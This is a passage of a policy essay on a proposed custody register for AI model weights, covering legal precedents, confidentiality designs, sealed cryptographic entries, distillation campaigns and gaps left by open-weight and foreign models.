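A register could avoid most of this problem by requiring notice instead of permission. If a developer can send a copy to a host first and file the entry within a week, the rule does not restrain the transfer. But if hosts may run only registered models, an official who can reject an entry can stop a model from operating, and the register becomes a licensing system. The law should therefore require the registry to accept any complete entry.

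A tax penalty would not remove the free speech objection either. Congress's power to tax was enough in *South Carolina v. Baker*, but that case did not involve speech. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the Court struck down a California rule that denied a property tax exemption to veterans who would not sign a loyalty declaration.

Even a simple list of holders can raise First Amendment problems. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it in writing. A list of everyone who had downloaded an open-weight model would raise a similar concern. Cloud companies that store a closed model under contract don't receive it to read or discuss it, so listing them is much less likely to raise that concern.

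Developers could cite *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) against a register. That decision struck down California's rule that charities give the state the names of their major donors. The Court objected that the state collected names from every charity but rarely used them to start investigations. California had promised to keep the donor forms confidential, but accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of them online. A register limited to a few closed frontier models would be easier to defend, particularly if the government could keep it confidential.

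## Keeping a custody register confidential

Developers asked to file custody records could cite California's accidental release of charities' donor forms as a reason to fear leaks. How much they should worry depends on what the register contains and who holds it.

### What a register needs to know

Developers and hosts have several separate things to keep secret, and a custody register needs only some of them.

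| Secret | Who could exploit it | What the register needs |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anyone with enough chips to run them | Nothing beyond codes that identify the file |
| The location of copies | Thieves and saboteurs | The site of each copy |
| Dealings between developers and hosts | Competitors and stock traders | The custodian and the dates |
| Government use | Foreign intelligence services | The same fields, for government copies |
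| What users do with the model | Blackmailers, competitors and the police | Nothing |

Secrecy isn't a reasonable excuse for a developer to refuse to register its weights, because nobody can reconstruct a terabyte of numbers from a 64-character hash. The register should leave out the secret phrases that reveal a watermark, because a thief who had them could check whether he had erased the mark.

The register doesn't need to include users' names or questions, which stay in the host's own records. An investigator looking into a leak will want logs of which employees and machines accessed the weight file, and a court can order the host to hand over those logs without users' conversations.

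Commercial dealings are harder to protect. The register can omit prices and contract terms, but the dates and custodians still reveal a good deal. If a developer's entries rose from four sites to twelve in February, a competitor could guess that the developer was about to launch a model and roughly how much demand it expected.

Confidentiality matters even more for government copies. Los Alamos announced that it had o3, but an intelligence agency might not want anyone to know which model it relies on. Officials with security clearances could keep a separate list of classified copies. If one of those copies leaked, however, an investigator without clearance would find no entry for it and might wrongly conclude that no one had registered it.

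Some entries also identify people, such as the employee who signs for the destruction of a copy. RAND named bribery and blackmail as methods of theft, and a list of people with access to weights or keys would help anyone who wanted to try either. A staff number that only the custodian can match to a name would be nearly as useful to an investigator as the name itself.

### Who could see the names of bondholders

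The names of registered bondholders stayed with the issuer or its transfer agent, and tax officials asked for them when they had a case. One use of the lists resembles a leak investigation, because officials started with the bond instead of a suspect. Some municipal bonds lost their tax exemption when the issuer broke its conditions. As Roberts explains, the IRS then tried to find the owners and collect tax on their interest, and registration made them easier to find. He had no evidence of how often this happened or how much tax the IRS recovered.

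A private company can refuse to show strangers its list of bondholders, but a state may not be able to, since its records are often open to the public. That made the freedom of information request for the names of all Michigan's registered bondholders a problem. The list would have been useful to burglars and to salesmen looking for wealthy customers.

Other states closed this gap by statute when they switched to registered bonds. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Public records; locations* (1983) exempts records of who owns the state's registered bonds from every state public-access law. The Kansas Legislature's *Registration records; exempt from public inspection* (2023) dates from May 1983 and does the same, as does the California Government Code's *Section 5060* (2023), which took effect that June. Connecticut's version, reproduced by FindLaw (2025), names the state's Freedom of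 Information Act. The wording is so similar that the states probably took it from a common model. All four also let the issuer keep the records inside or outside the state.

These laws stop a stranger from getting the list through a public records request, but a tax inspector can still use the powers that tax law gives him. North Carolina also left one part of the list open so that the public could see which of these bonds public bodies owned.

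A federal weight register would need a similar clause. The Freedom of Information Act already exempts trade secrets, confidential commercial information and properly classified records, but an agency would have to defend those exemptions request by request. An explicit exemption would be safer. Congress could follow North Carolina and exclude the government's own unclassified copies from that exemption, so that citizens could find out which models their agencies hold.

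### Europe's registers of company owners

The European Union tried a much more open approach with its registers of companies' beneficial owners. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) gives the history. A 2015 directive required every member state to set up a register. Authorities could use it, and so could banks and others checking their customers, but members of the public had to show a "legitimate interest", which the directive didn't define. In 2018 the EU dropped this condition and opened the registers to everyone.

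In 2018 the Czech branch of Transparency International used Slovakia's public register to identify the Czech prime minister as the sole beneficiary of a large agricultural company. Outside journalists or researchers might similarly notice that a public weight register omitted a copy of a model, but few of them would ever have been inside the data centre holding the copy.

In November 2022 the Court of Justice of the EU struck down general public access to registers of companies' owners. It held that the intrusion into owners' privacy was neither limited to what was strictly necessary nor proportionate to the aim of fighting money laundering (*Judgment of the Court in Joined Cases C-37/20 and C-601/20*, 2022). At least eight countries immediately suspended public access, and journalists lost it too, although the court had acknowledged their legitimate interest.

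One of the plaintiffs had argued that a public register could lead to kidnappings by revealing who was rich and where they lived. Transparency International EU, which campaigns for open registers, considers this overstated because the registers don't give anyone's net worth or list a company's assets, and owners can usually give a work address. That is a fair answer for most companies, but not for a public weight register, where an entry would identify both a very valuable asset and the building that contains it.

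The EU's replacement directive, adopted in 2024, gives different people different access. In the text from the Council of the EU, tax, police and other authorities can search the registers directly and immediately, without the company finding out. Journalists, campaigners and academics who work on money laundering count as having a legitimate interest, as does someone about to do business with the company. They see the owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence and stake in the company. Registry staff have to:

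- check the applicant's identity at every visit;
- normally answer a first request within 12 working days;
- refuse only on listed grounds, such as a reasonable concern that the applicant will misuse the information;
- record who looked at an entry.

Beneficial owners can ask who has looked them up in the register, but if it was a journalist or campaigner, they learn only that person's occupation. The European Union's *Exceptions to the access rules to beneficial ownership registers* (2024) adds an exemption for owners who would face a disproportionate risk of kidnapping, blackmail or violence if others could see their details. The exemption restricts access by private users of the register, including banks, but not by the authorities.

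Much of this is not yet in place. Member states had to adopt the access rules by 10 July 2026, and on 25 September the European Commission sent formal notices to 18 that had not reported doing so in full. Abbott Pugh (*Two months on*, 2026) checked all 18 on 25 November, the deadline for their replies. Only Austria had brought new rules into force. Greece had passed a law but not started the service, and Germany, Poland and the Netherlands had bills in parliament. He found no new step in eleven countries, though some of the 18, including France and Luxembourg, already offered a form of legitimate-interest access.

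The Court of Justice of the EU has also applied its reasoning to shareholders. Latvia put the personal details of all shareholders in public limited companies online, and 17 minority shareholders complained. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026) holds that EU law does not allow such publication without conditions on access. The judges objected that unidentified users could download the data in bulk, and that anyone could keep and spread it once it was public.

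These rulings protect individuals, and a cloud company would have a much weaker claim to a private life, but the practical points still apply. A government that published the locations of model weights by mistake could take the page down but not retrieve the copies people had already made. A log of every search would also matter more for a weight register than for a company register, because an official who sold a single entry could do serious damage.

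### The American register of company owners

The United States built a central register that was closed to the public. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau. Federal agencies could consult the database for law enforcement and national security. State and local police needed a court's permission, and banks needed the customer's consent.

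The Treasury has since abandoned most beneficial ownership reporting. An interim rule in March 2025 exempted American companies. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced in August that the exemption was permanent and that FinCEN would delete what Americans had already reported. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains that the duty now covers only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States. They must report their foreign owners but not their American ones. Aschettino's *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting* describes the deletion as a one-time operation coordinated with the National Archives.

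Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent justified the change by citing the burden on millions of law-abiding business owners. That would be a weaker objection to a weight register, which would cover perhaps a few dozen organisations that already employ security staff. But the episode shows that an administration can largely empty a central register without a new act of Congress. Bond lists were less vulnerable because transfer agents needed them to pay interest, whether or not the IRS asked to see them.

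Deleting register entries would be especially damaging for weights, because someone could steal a copy in 2027 and post it in 2029, long after the host had destroyed the original. The EU keeps a company's entry for five years after the company closes, and longer in some criminal cases. A weight register would need to keep entries for destroyed copies at least that long.

### The register as a map for thieves

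The most serious objection to a central register is that it would help the people it is meant to catch. A thief who broke into it would learn where every copy of every frontier model was, who held the keys, and which copies were on little-used machines. Without the register, he would have to find this out one company at a time.

Hackers have broken into comparable government records. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people, including many with security clearances. In January 2024 an intruder got into a federal system where chemical plants filed their security plans. The agency in charge found no evidence of data theft but warned the plants that the intruder might have had access to their data.

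Each developer would still need its own list of sites, so a central register would add to the risk of exposure. Suppose a thief has a 2 percent chance each year of stealing a developer's list and, independently, a 2 percent chance of stealing the central register. The yearly chance that the developer's sites become known rises from 2 percent to just under 4 percent, and stealing the register would expose every other developer's sites too. These percentages are invented, and the risk could be higher if the register were badly run.

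A capable spy service would learn little from the register that it couldn't learn elsewhere, and would still need other information. Large data centres are hard to hide, developers often announce their cloud partners, and most thieves would break in over a network rather than in person. The register would be most useful to them for finding neglected copies, such as an old backup in a lightly guarded building, but those are also the copies that inspectors most need to know about.

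A register could omit exact addresses. Scher and Thiergart note that chips able to prove their location could reveal only the general area. An entry that gave only the region would show that a copy had left the country, but not that a host had moved it to a less secure building nearby.

### Leaving the lists with custodians

The government could copy the bond system and leave each list with the company that made it. The registry would then hold only a directory of developers and hosts, with someone to contact at each. A thief would have to break into every company to get all the lists.

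The developer's list would record sending copy 2 to Host B, and Host B's list would record receiving it. Investigators who obtained both lists could check one against the other. But they could no longer search all the lists at once, so they might have to ask every company in the directory about a suspicious file, and they would have to ask the organisation they suspected. European officials can search a company register without alerting the company, but a request to a host for its own list would alert it immediately, and it could rewrite the list before handing it over.

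### Sealed entries

Cryptography can prevent the rewriting. A commitment is a code that fixes what a record contains without revealing it, much like a sealed envelope left with a notary. The custodian would compute:

commitment = hash(entry + random number)

The custodian sends the registry only the commitment, a hash of the entry and a random number, and keeps the entry and the number. If a court later orders the custodian to open the entry, it hands over both, and the registry recomputes the hash. If the custodian has altered a single character, the result won't match the commitment. The registry also records when each commitment arrived, so the custodian can't backdate one.

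Including a secret 256-bit random number in each entry stops people from guessing its contents. Without it, an entry recording only a custodian, site and date could take just 365,000 forms if there were 10 possible custodians, 100 sites and 365 dates. A laptop could hash all of them in about a second and see which one matched.

A separate commitment for every copy would still reveal how many copies there were and when the developer added more. To avoid this, the developer could send one code each week for its whole list, whether or not anything had changed. It would hash the entries in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and continue until one code remained. With 1,024 entries, this takes ten rounds. To open one entry, the developer would reveal that entry, its random number and ten intermediate codes, and the other 1,023 entries would stay sealed.

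Nobody at the registry could read sealed entries, so officials couldn't notice that a host had forgotten a backup, or that the developer's list and the host's list disagreed. A commitment proves only that the custodian hasn't changed the entry since filing it. The entry could have been false from the beginning, and a copy that the custodian never listed has no entry to open. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective ways of checking claims about AI development, and a sealed register would depend heavily on both.

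A zero-knowledge proof, which Allen and colleagues describe as letting people prove they know a secret without disclosing it, could recover some of the routine checks. For example, a host could prove that its sealed list named only approved sites, or that this month's total followed correctly from last month's. Allen and colleagues warn that people in the cryptocurrency industry often apply the term to proofs that are merely short and may not hide anything, so a registry would have to check that any system it bought kept the list hidden. Even a genuine proof could not show that the list matched the machines in the building.

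A custodian might also refuse to open an entry, or claim to have lost the random number. The law should treat an entry that the custodian can't open as if the custodian had never made it. Alternatively, the registry could store full, encrypted entries and split the key among a court, the registry and an independent auditor, so that any two of them could open an entry. Investigators could then read it without warning the custodian. But all the entries would be in one place again, and a thief who obtained two parts of the key could read them.

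### Court orders and visiting inspectors

With either design, the law has to specify who can order an entry opened. Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from officials who were merely curious or wanted to help a competitor. An investigator with a leaked file whose fingerprint matched a registered model should have little trouble getting an order.

The investigator would lose time, and before there was a case, nobody could search the register for odd patterns, such as a host that received far more copies than it seemed to need. If a spy stole weights and kept quiet, there might never be enough evidence to ask for an order to open it. To limit the delay, a judge could order companies on the day the leak appeared to preserve their logs, and decide later which entries to open.

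Inspectors could check the lists for mistakes before a leak by reading them at the custodians' premises and taking no copies. As a precedent, the IAEA's standard agreement for nuclear inspections lets a government ask inspectors to study particularly sensitive design information on its own premises, provided the information remains available for them to examine again.

This arrangement makes it harder to match different companies' records. Host A's list might show a copy going to another host whose list has no record of receiving it, and an inspector who saw the two lists months apart could easily miss the mismatch. An inspector who had no copy of a list would also struggle to prove later what it had contained. Comparing the list with the sealed code for that week would solve this problem, but it wouldn't help inspectors find mismatches between companies.

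### One investigation with sealed entries

Suppose the developer in the earlier example and its three hosts keep their own lists and send the registry a sealed code every week. The registry also has the model's fingerprint, but nobody inspects the sites. As before, Host B records its Ohio copy, copy 2, as destroyed on 3 June but forgets the overnight backup. On 20 June an employee copies the backup to a portable drive.

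The model appears on a forum on 8 September. The investigation goes like this:

1. Registry officials compare fingerprints and identify the developer. They don't have to open any entries.
2. A judge orders companies to preserve their logs. The officials don't know which hosts have the model, so the order goes to every host in the directory. Host B keeps logs for 180 days, so the order saves everything back to 12 March, the day copy 2 arrived. Each day of delay would have lost a day of logs.
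3. The developer gives an independent examiner the secret phrases, and the examiner reads the watermark. The developer then opens the entry that contains this mark, which is the one for copy 2. Because it sealed that entry in March, it cannot now assign the mark to a different host.
4. The judge orders Host B to open its own entry for copy 2. Both companies' entries match their sealed codes and agree that the copy was in Ohio from 12 March to 3 June.

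So far the design has worked well. The investigators have found the right host and site without learning that a national laboratory has the model or that Host B has another copy in Oregon.

But the investigators find nothing in the Ohio logs for 12 March to 3 June, because the theft happened on 20 June. Host B sealed its record of the destruction on time and never altered it, but the record was wrong. In the earlier version, the inspectors' count had already revealed the backup. Here the investigators have to suspect that the destruction record is mistaken and get Host B to search its old storage. The later logs still exist because the judge's order covered them, but the investigators may lose weeks before they check them.

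An inspector could have visited Ohio in early June, read Host B's list on the premises and checked the storage against it. The inspector could then have found the backup before anyone stole it, without any list of sites having to leave the building.

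## Models a custody register would not reach

An inspector could find Host B's forgotten backup because the model is closed, the host is in the United States and the copy arrived after the register began. Many capable models fail at least one of these conditions. A rival can also reproduce much of a model's ability without having a copy.

### Training on another model's answers

A company that distils a model works from its answers and never needs its weights. The process goes roughly like this:

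1. The company writes a large set of prompts in areas where its own model is weak, such as fixing faulty software.
2. It sends them to the stronger model and saves the answers, including the reasoning steps if it can get them.
3. It throws out the bad answers. With software, it can do this automatically by running each program against tests.
4. It trains its own model to reproduce the remaining answers, one token at a time.
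5. It tests the result and collects more answers wherever the model is still weak.

In the fourth step, the training program calculates a penalty for each token of a saved answer:

penalty = −ln(probability that the company's model gave to that token)

If the model gives the token a 20 percent chance, the penalty is 1.61. The program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, which falls to 0.22 by the time the model gives the token an 80 percent chance. After training on enough answers, the model can often solve similar problems it has never seen.

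Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Their smaller model learned from the probabilities that a larger one gave to every possible answer. A company using a rival's API usually gets only the text, so it needs many more answers to train on. It also needs a fairly capable model to start from and the chips to train it.

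### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published a joint warning titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

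According to the agencies, the companies got around regional restrictions through cloud providers, resellers that hide user details, and grey-market proxies known as "transfer stations". They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. If a provider blocked one route, their software switched to another.

A single account in such a campaign can look ordinary. CyberScoop reports Anthropic's claim that Alibaba used 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million interactions with Claude over six weeks. That averages about 27 a day per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed.

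Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone may download.

The agencies also conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development. The volume alone doesn't establish this. According to its technical report, DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, thousands of times more than a few billion. A few billion well-chosen tokens late in training can matter far more than their share of the data suggests, but outsiders can't easily tell how much they mattered here.

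China rejected the accusations the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique, said some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, and said China would take countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Chan's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

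The ministry had made a similar argument in the summer about Moonshot's Kimi K3. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated that statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In its introduction, the center notes that the ministry denied the distillation while also calling the practice widespread in both countries.

Kimi K3 shows how hard such claims are to settle. The agencies say Moonshot trained it partly on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and then switched it off for nearly three weeks. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so it would have had less than a month to collect Fable 5's answers, which is possible for a late stage of training. In July, researchers interviewed for *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed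 to a lack of evidence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's models (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). By 30 September, OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

Large-scale distillation very probably took place. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) cited separate disclosures by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. According to Just Security, Microsoft's researchers had noticed people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024. It is much less certain how much of the Chinese companies' progress distillation explains.

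A custody register would not record any of this activity, because no weight file leaves the developer or its hosts. The distilled model also lacks the original's watermark and fingerprint. Records of customers and their usage would be more useful. The agencies recommend that AI companies look for suspicious patterns of use, share their findings with one another, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. These measures can inconvenience honest customers, and Toner notes that companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

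Distillation doesn't remove the reason to protect weights, however. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, says that foreign distillers cannot replicate the full capabilities of American models and instead sell similar models at lower prices, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A developer can also cut off a distiller's accounts, but it can't disable a stolen copy of the weights. A rival can't distil a model it has no way to query, so theft is the greater danger before release.

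### How far behind open-weight models are

Nobody could keep a useful list of who holds an open-weight model, since anyone may download it and pass it on. How large a gap this leaves in a custody register depends on how close such models are in capability to the best closed ones, which researchers have measured in several ways.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. The research group Epoch AI used its own index, which combines many tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of tasks that models can complete. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with private ones.

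| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo, on 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

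Mozilla found that closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. The length that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so their lead equals 4.4 months of progress. For open models, the length doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but that is a lot to assume from trends this short.

The larger gap on private benchmarks may be a better guide to performance on real work, because developers can't tune their models to questions they haven't seen. All of these estimates leave out closed models that developers haven't released. A thief who stole one of those could be further ahead of the public than any figure in the table.

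### Open-weight models and federal review

The voluntary federal review of new models excludes open-weight ones. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the unpublished framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. The government wants the closed models under review to stay in high-security environments for the 30 days before release, with detailed logs of who had access, which would be close to a temporary custody record.

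The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told AI companies in August that they were considering including open-weight models. Fortune (2026) notes that the exemption seems to leave Chinese models, which worry Washington most, outside the policy. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) replies that open and closed models have different life cycles, and that the same checkpoint for both would add paperwork without giving equal protection. That is right about custody after release, but a safety test before release could be just as informative for an open-weight model. Tech Policy Press takes roughly this position, opposing any ban on open models but arguing that their developers should have to reduce the risks.

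Open release has benefits that a register could reduce. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa who can diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Few of these users could rent an equivalent service. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare.

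The same freedom helps attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which Z.ai's GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. Listing everyone who has downloaded GLM 5.3 would not stop such an attack.

A register could still cover an open-weight model until its release. The developer would record each copy as it would for a closed model, then close the entries when it published the weights. A theft in March would matter even if the developer planned to publish in June, particularly if it had not finished training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Developers shouldn't be able to avoid earlier reporting duties by publishing the model after a copy goes missing.

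### Developers in other countries

Most of the leading open-weight models now come from outside the United States. The timeline of important releases in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) has ten entries from January 2025 to August 2026. Nine are from five Chinese companies and one, gpt-oss, is American. An American register would list none of the copies those five companies hold unless the companies had some reason to comply.

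Foreign issuers followed the American conditions for selling bearer bonds abroad to avoid an excise tax. A Chinese developer that gives its weights away has no comparable reason to file entries in a US register. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a person familiar with the federal framework said it depends on companies wanting to be in the US government's good graces and added, "China doesn't care about that."

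Foreign developers can use American restrictions to promote their own models. Lawfare reports that the day after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic of 12 June 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use it, and promised borderless access. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Such models take more than a day or two to train, so the letter can't have caused these projects, but it gave Z.ai a good sales argument.

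A custody register should push fewer customers abroad than that letter did, because it wouldn't interrupt anyone's service. It might push some developers abroad, as the British Virgin Islands' custody rules pushed Mossack Fonseca's clients to Panama. But moving would be harder for a frontier developer than for a company that administers bearer shares, which can move its files in an afternoon. The developer would have to move its staff and find thousands of advanced chips in another country, and the United States could require an export licence for the weights.

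American officials have some power over foreign models that run on American computers. According to Axios, the Trump administration has considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. It has also considered adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, which would mean Americans needed a licence to access their models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control of published weights. A rule for hosts could reveal which American data centres run a Chinese model, but not who runs the same model in Shanghai or on a computer at home.

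A register that leaves out foreign developers can't identify everyone who could use a dangerous model, but it could still help investigators find out how an American developer's weights escaped. A model trained entirely in China isn't a copy of those weights, so its absence from the register wouldn't hinder that search. If a Chinese model were a disguised copy of an American one, investigators could use a fingerprint test to identify the original and then consult the register.

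### Copies made before the register begins

Unlike old bearer bonds, which eventually matured, old model weights don't stop working. Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, works as well today as it did then.

Weights quickly lose their advantage as newer models are released. The research firm SemiAnalysis averaged models' scores on four tests, counting the best result of the period as 100. Llama 2 scored 39.9, about half of the 75.7 scored by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. A year later Llama 3.1 scored 86, and in December 2024 DeepSeek V3 reached 94.1, almost level with GPT-4o at 95.5. A secret copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights would have been valuable in 2023 but nearly worthless by the end of 2024, because by then anyone could download a better model.

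If a register began on 1 January 2027 and open-weight models still trailed closed ones by three or four months, an open-weight model would match the best closed model on the market that day by about the end of April. After that, a criminal would gain little from an unregistered old copy. This gap in the register's coverage would therefore shrink much faster than it did with bonds, some of which could stay in use for decades.

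A model's obsolescence is less reassuring when the danger depends on what the model can do rather than how it compares with others. If a model from 2026 could help someone make a biological weapon, it could still do so in 2030, even if better models existed. Defences may improve in the meantime. Software companies fix the flaws that an old model can find, but they can't fix the human body's vulnerability to biological weapons.

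The rule should therefore require an opening inventory. Every developer and host would list the copies of covered models that it held on the first day, and would have a few months to report forgotten ones without penalty. This would be stricter than the 1982 statute, though France required something similar for its old bearer shares. Some developers, such as Anthropic, couldn't avoid the inventory by deleting their old models, because they have promised to keep them.

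The inventory would miss copies that had already been stolen, because the thieves would not report them. And if a developer had given identical files to several hosts before the register began, a later leak could have come from any of them. The developer could send each host a new copy with its own watermark and ask the host to destroy the old one. The watermarks would help to trace thefts after the exchange, but not before it.

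### What partial coverage is worth

Because of these gaps, a government can't use a register to find out who has access to advanced AI in general. A register can still help it trace closed models from developers and hosts it can reach.

An engineer tempted to sell or post the weights may decide not to if each copy has its own mark and somebody will check the access logs. None of the four gaps weakens this deterrent much, because the engineer's employer is on the register whatever Moonshot or Z.ai does. The deterrent is strongest for people who want to stay in the country and keep their careers. It has little effect on an agent who plans to leave before anyone notices, or one whose government will never publish the weights.

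A register would also help establish which custodian was responsible for a leak. If a developer and three hosts all deny losing a model, each has good reason to blame the others, and victims of an attack that used the model would have trouble suing any of them without better evidence. The register would still help if criminals could get similar models elsewhere, although victims would then find it harder to prove that the leak made the attack possible.

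Preventing theft protects more of a developer's lead when the model is new. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in July. Someone who steals the weights in January has them six months before the public can download anything as good, compared with one month for someone who steals them in June. Most of the benefit therefore comes from guarding models before and shortly after release, when relatively few copies exist.

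Supporters can argue that this is enough to justify the cost. To use invented numbers, if 30 organisations each spent $2 million a year on keeping records, the total would be $60 million. If a theft would do $3 billion of damage, the register would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of a theft by two percentage points. It might well reduce the chance by less, since it helps mostly after a theft. But developers need much of the same information to protect their models anyway, so the additional cost should be lower than $60 million.

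Critics can reply that spending the same money and engineers' time on better security would do more. A register helps only if someone discovers the leak, while encrypting the weights and limiting how fast data can leave a building could stop a spy whose theft would never be discovered. These measures also protect a model from a foreign government that does not fear American penalties.

Others would focus on controlling chips. A company needs chips to run a model at scale whether it trained, distilled, downloaded or stole the model, so chip controls apply to all four gaps. The record so far is mixed. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that export controls limit the computing power available to Chinese companies but notes that DeepSeek still produced highly competitive open-weight models. Just Security argues that controls may buy time but can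 no longer determine who leads in AI. Kratsios has also accused Moonshot of getting access to banned Nvidia chips. If he is right, chip controls have gaps too.

Security should get the next dollar, because preventing a theft is worth more than tracing one. But a company has to know where its copies are before it can secure them, so any serious security programme should include a list of copies. That leaves the question of whether to pay for outsiders to check the list. These checks would rarely be worthwhile for an old model that open-weight models have overtaken, unless it had some unusually dangerous ability. A government with few inspectors should send them first to the sites that hold unreleased models.
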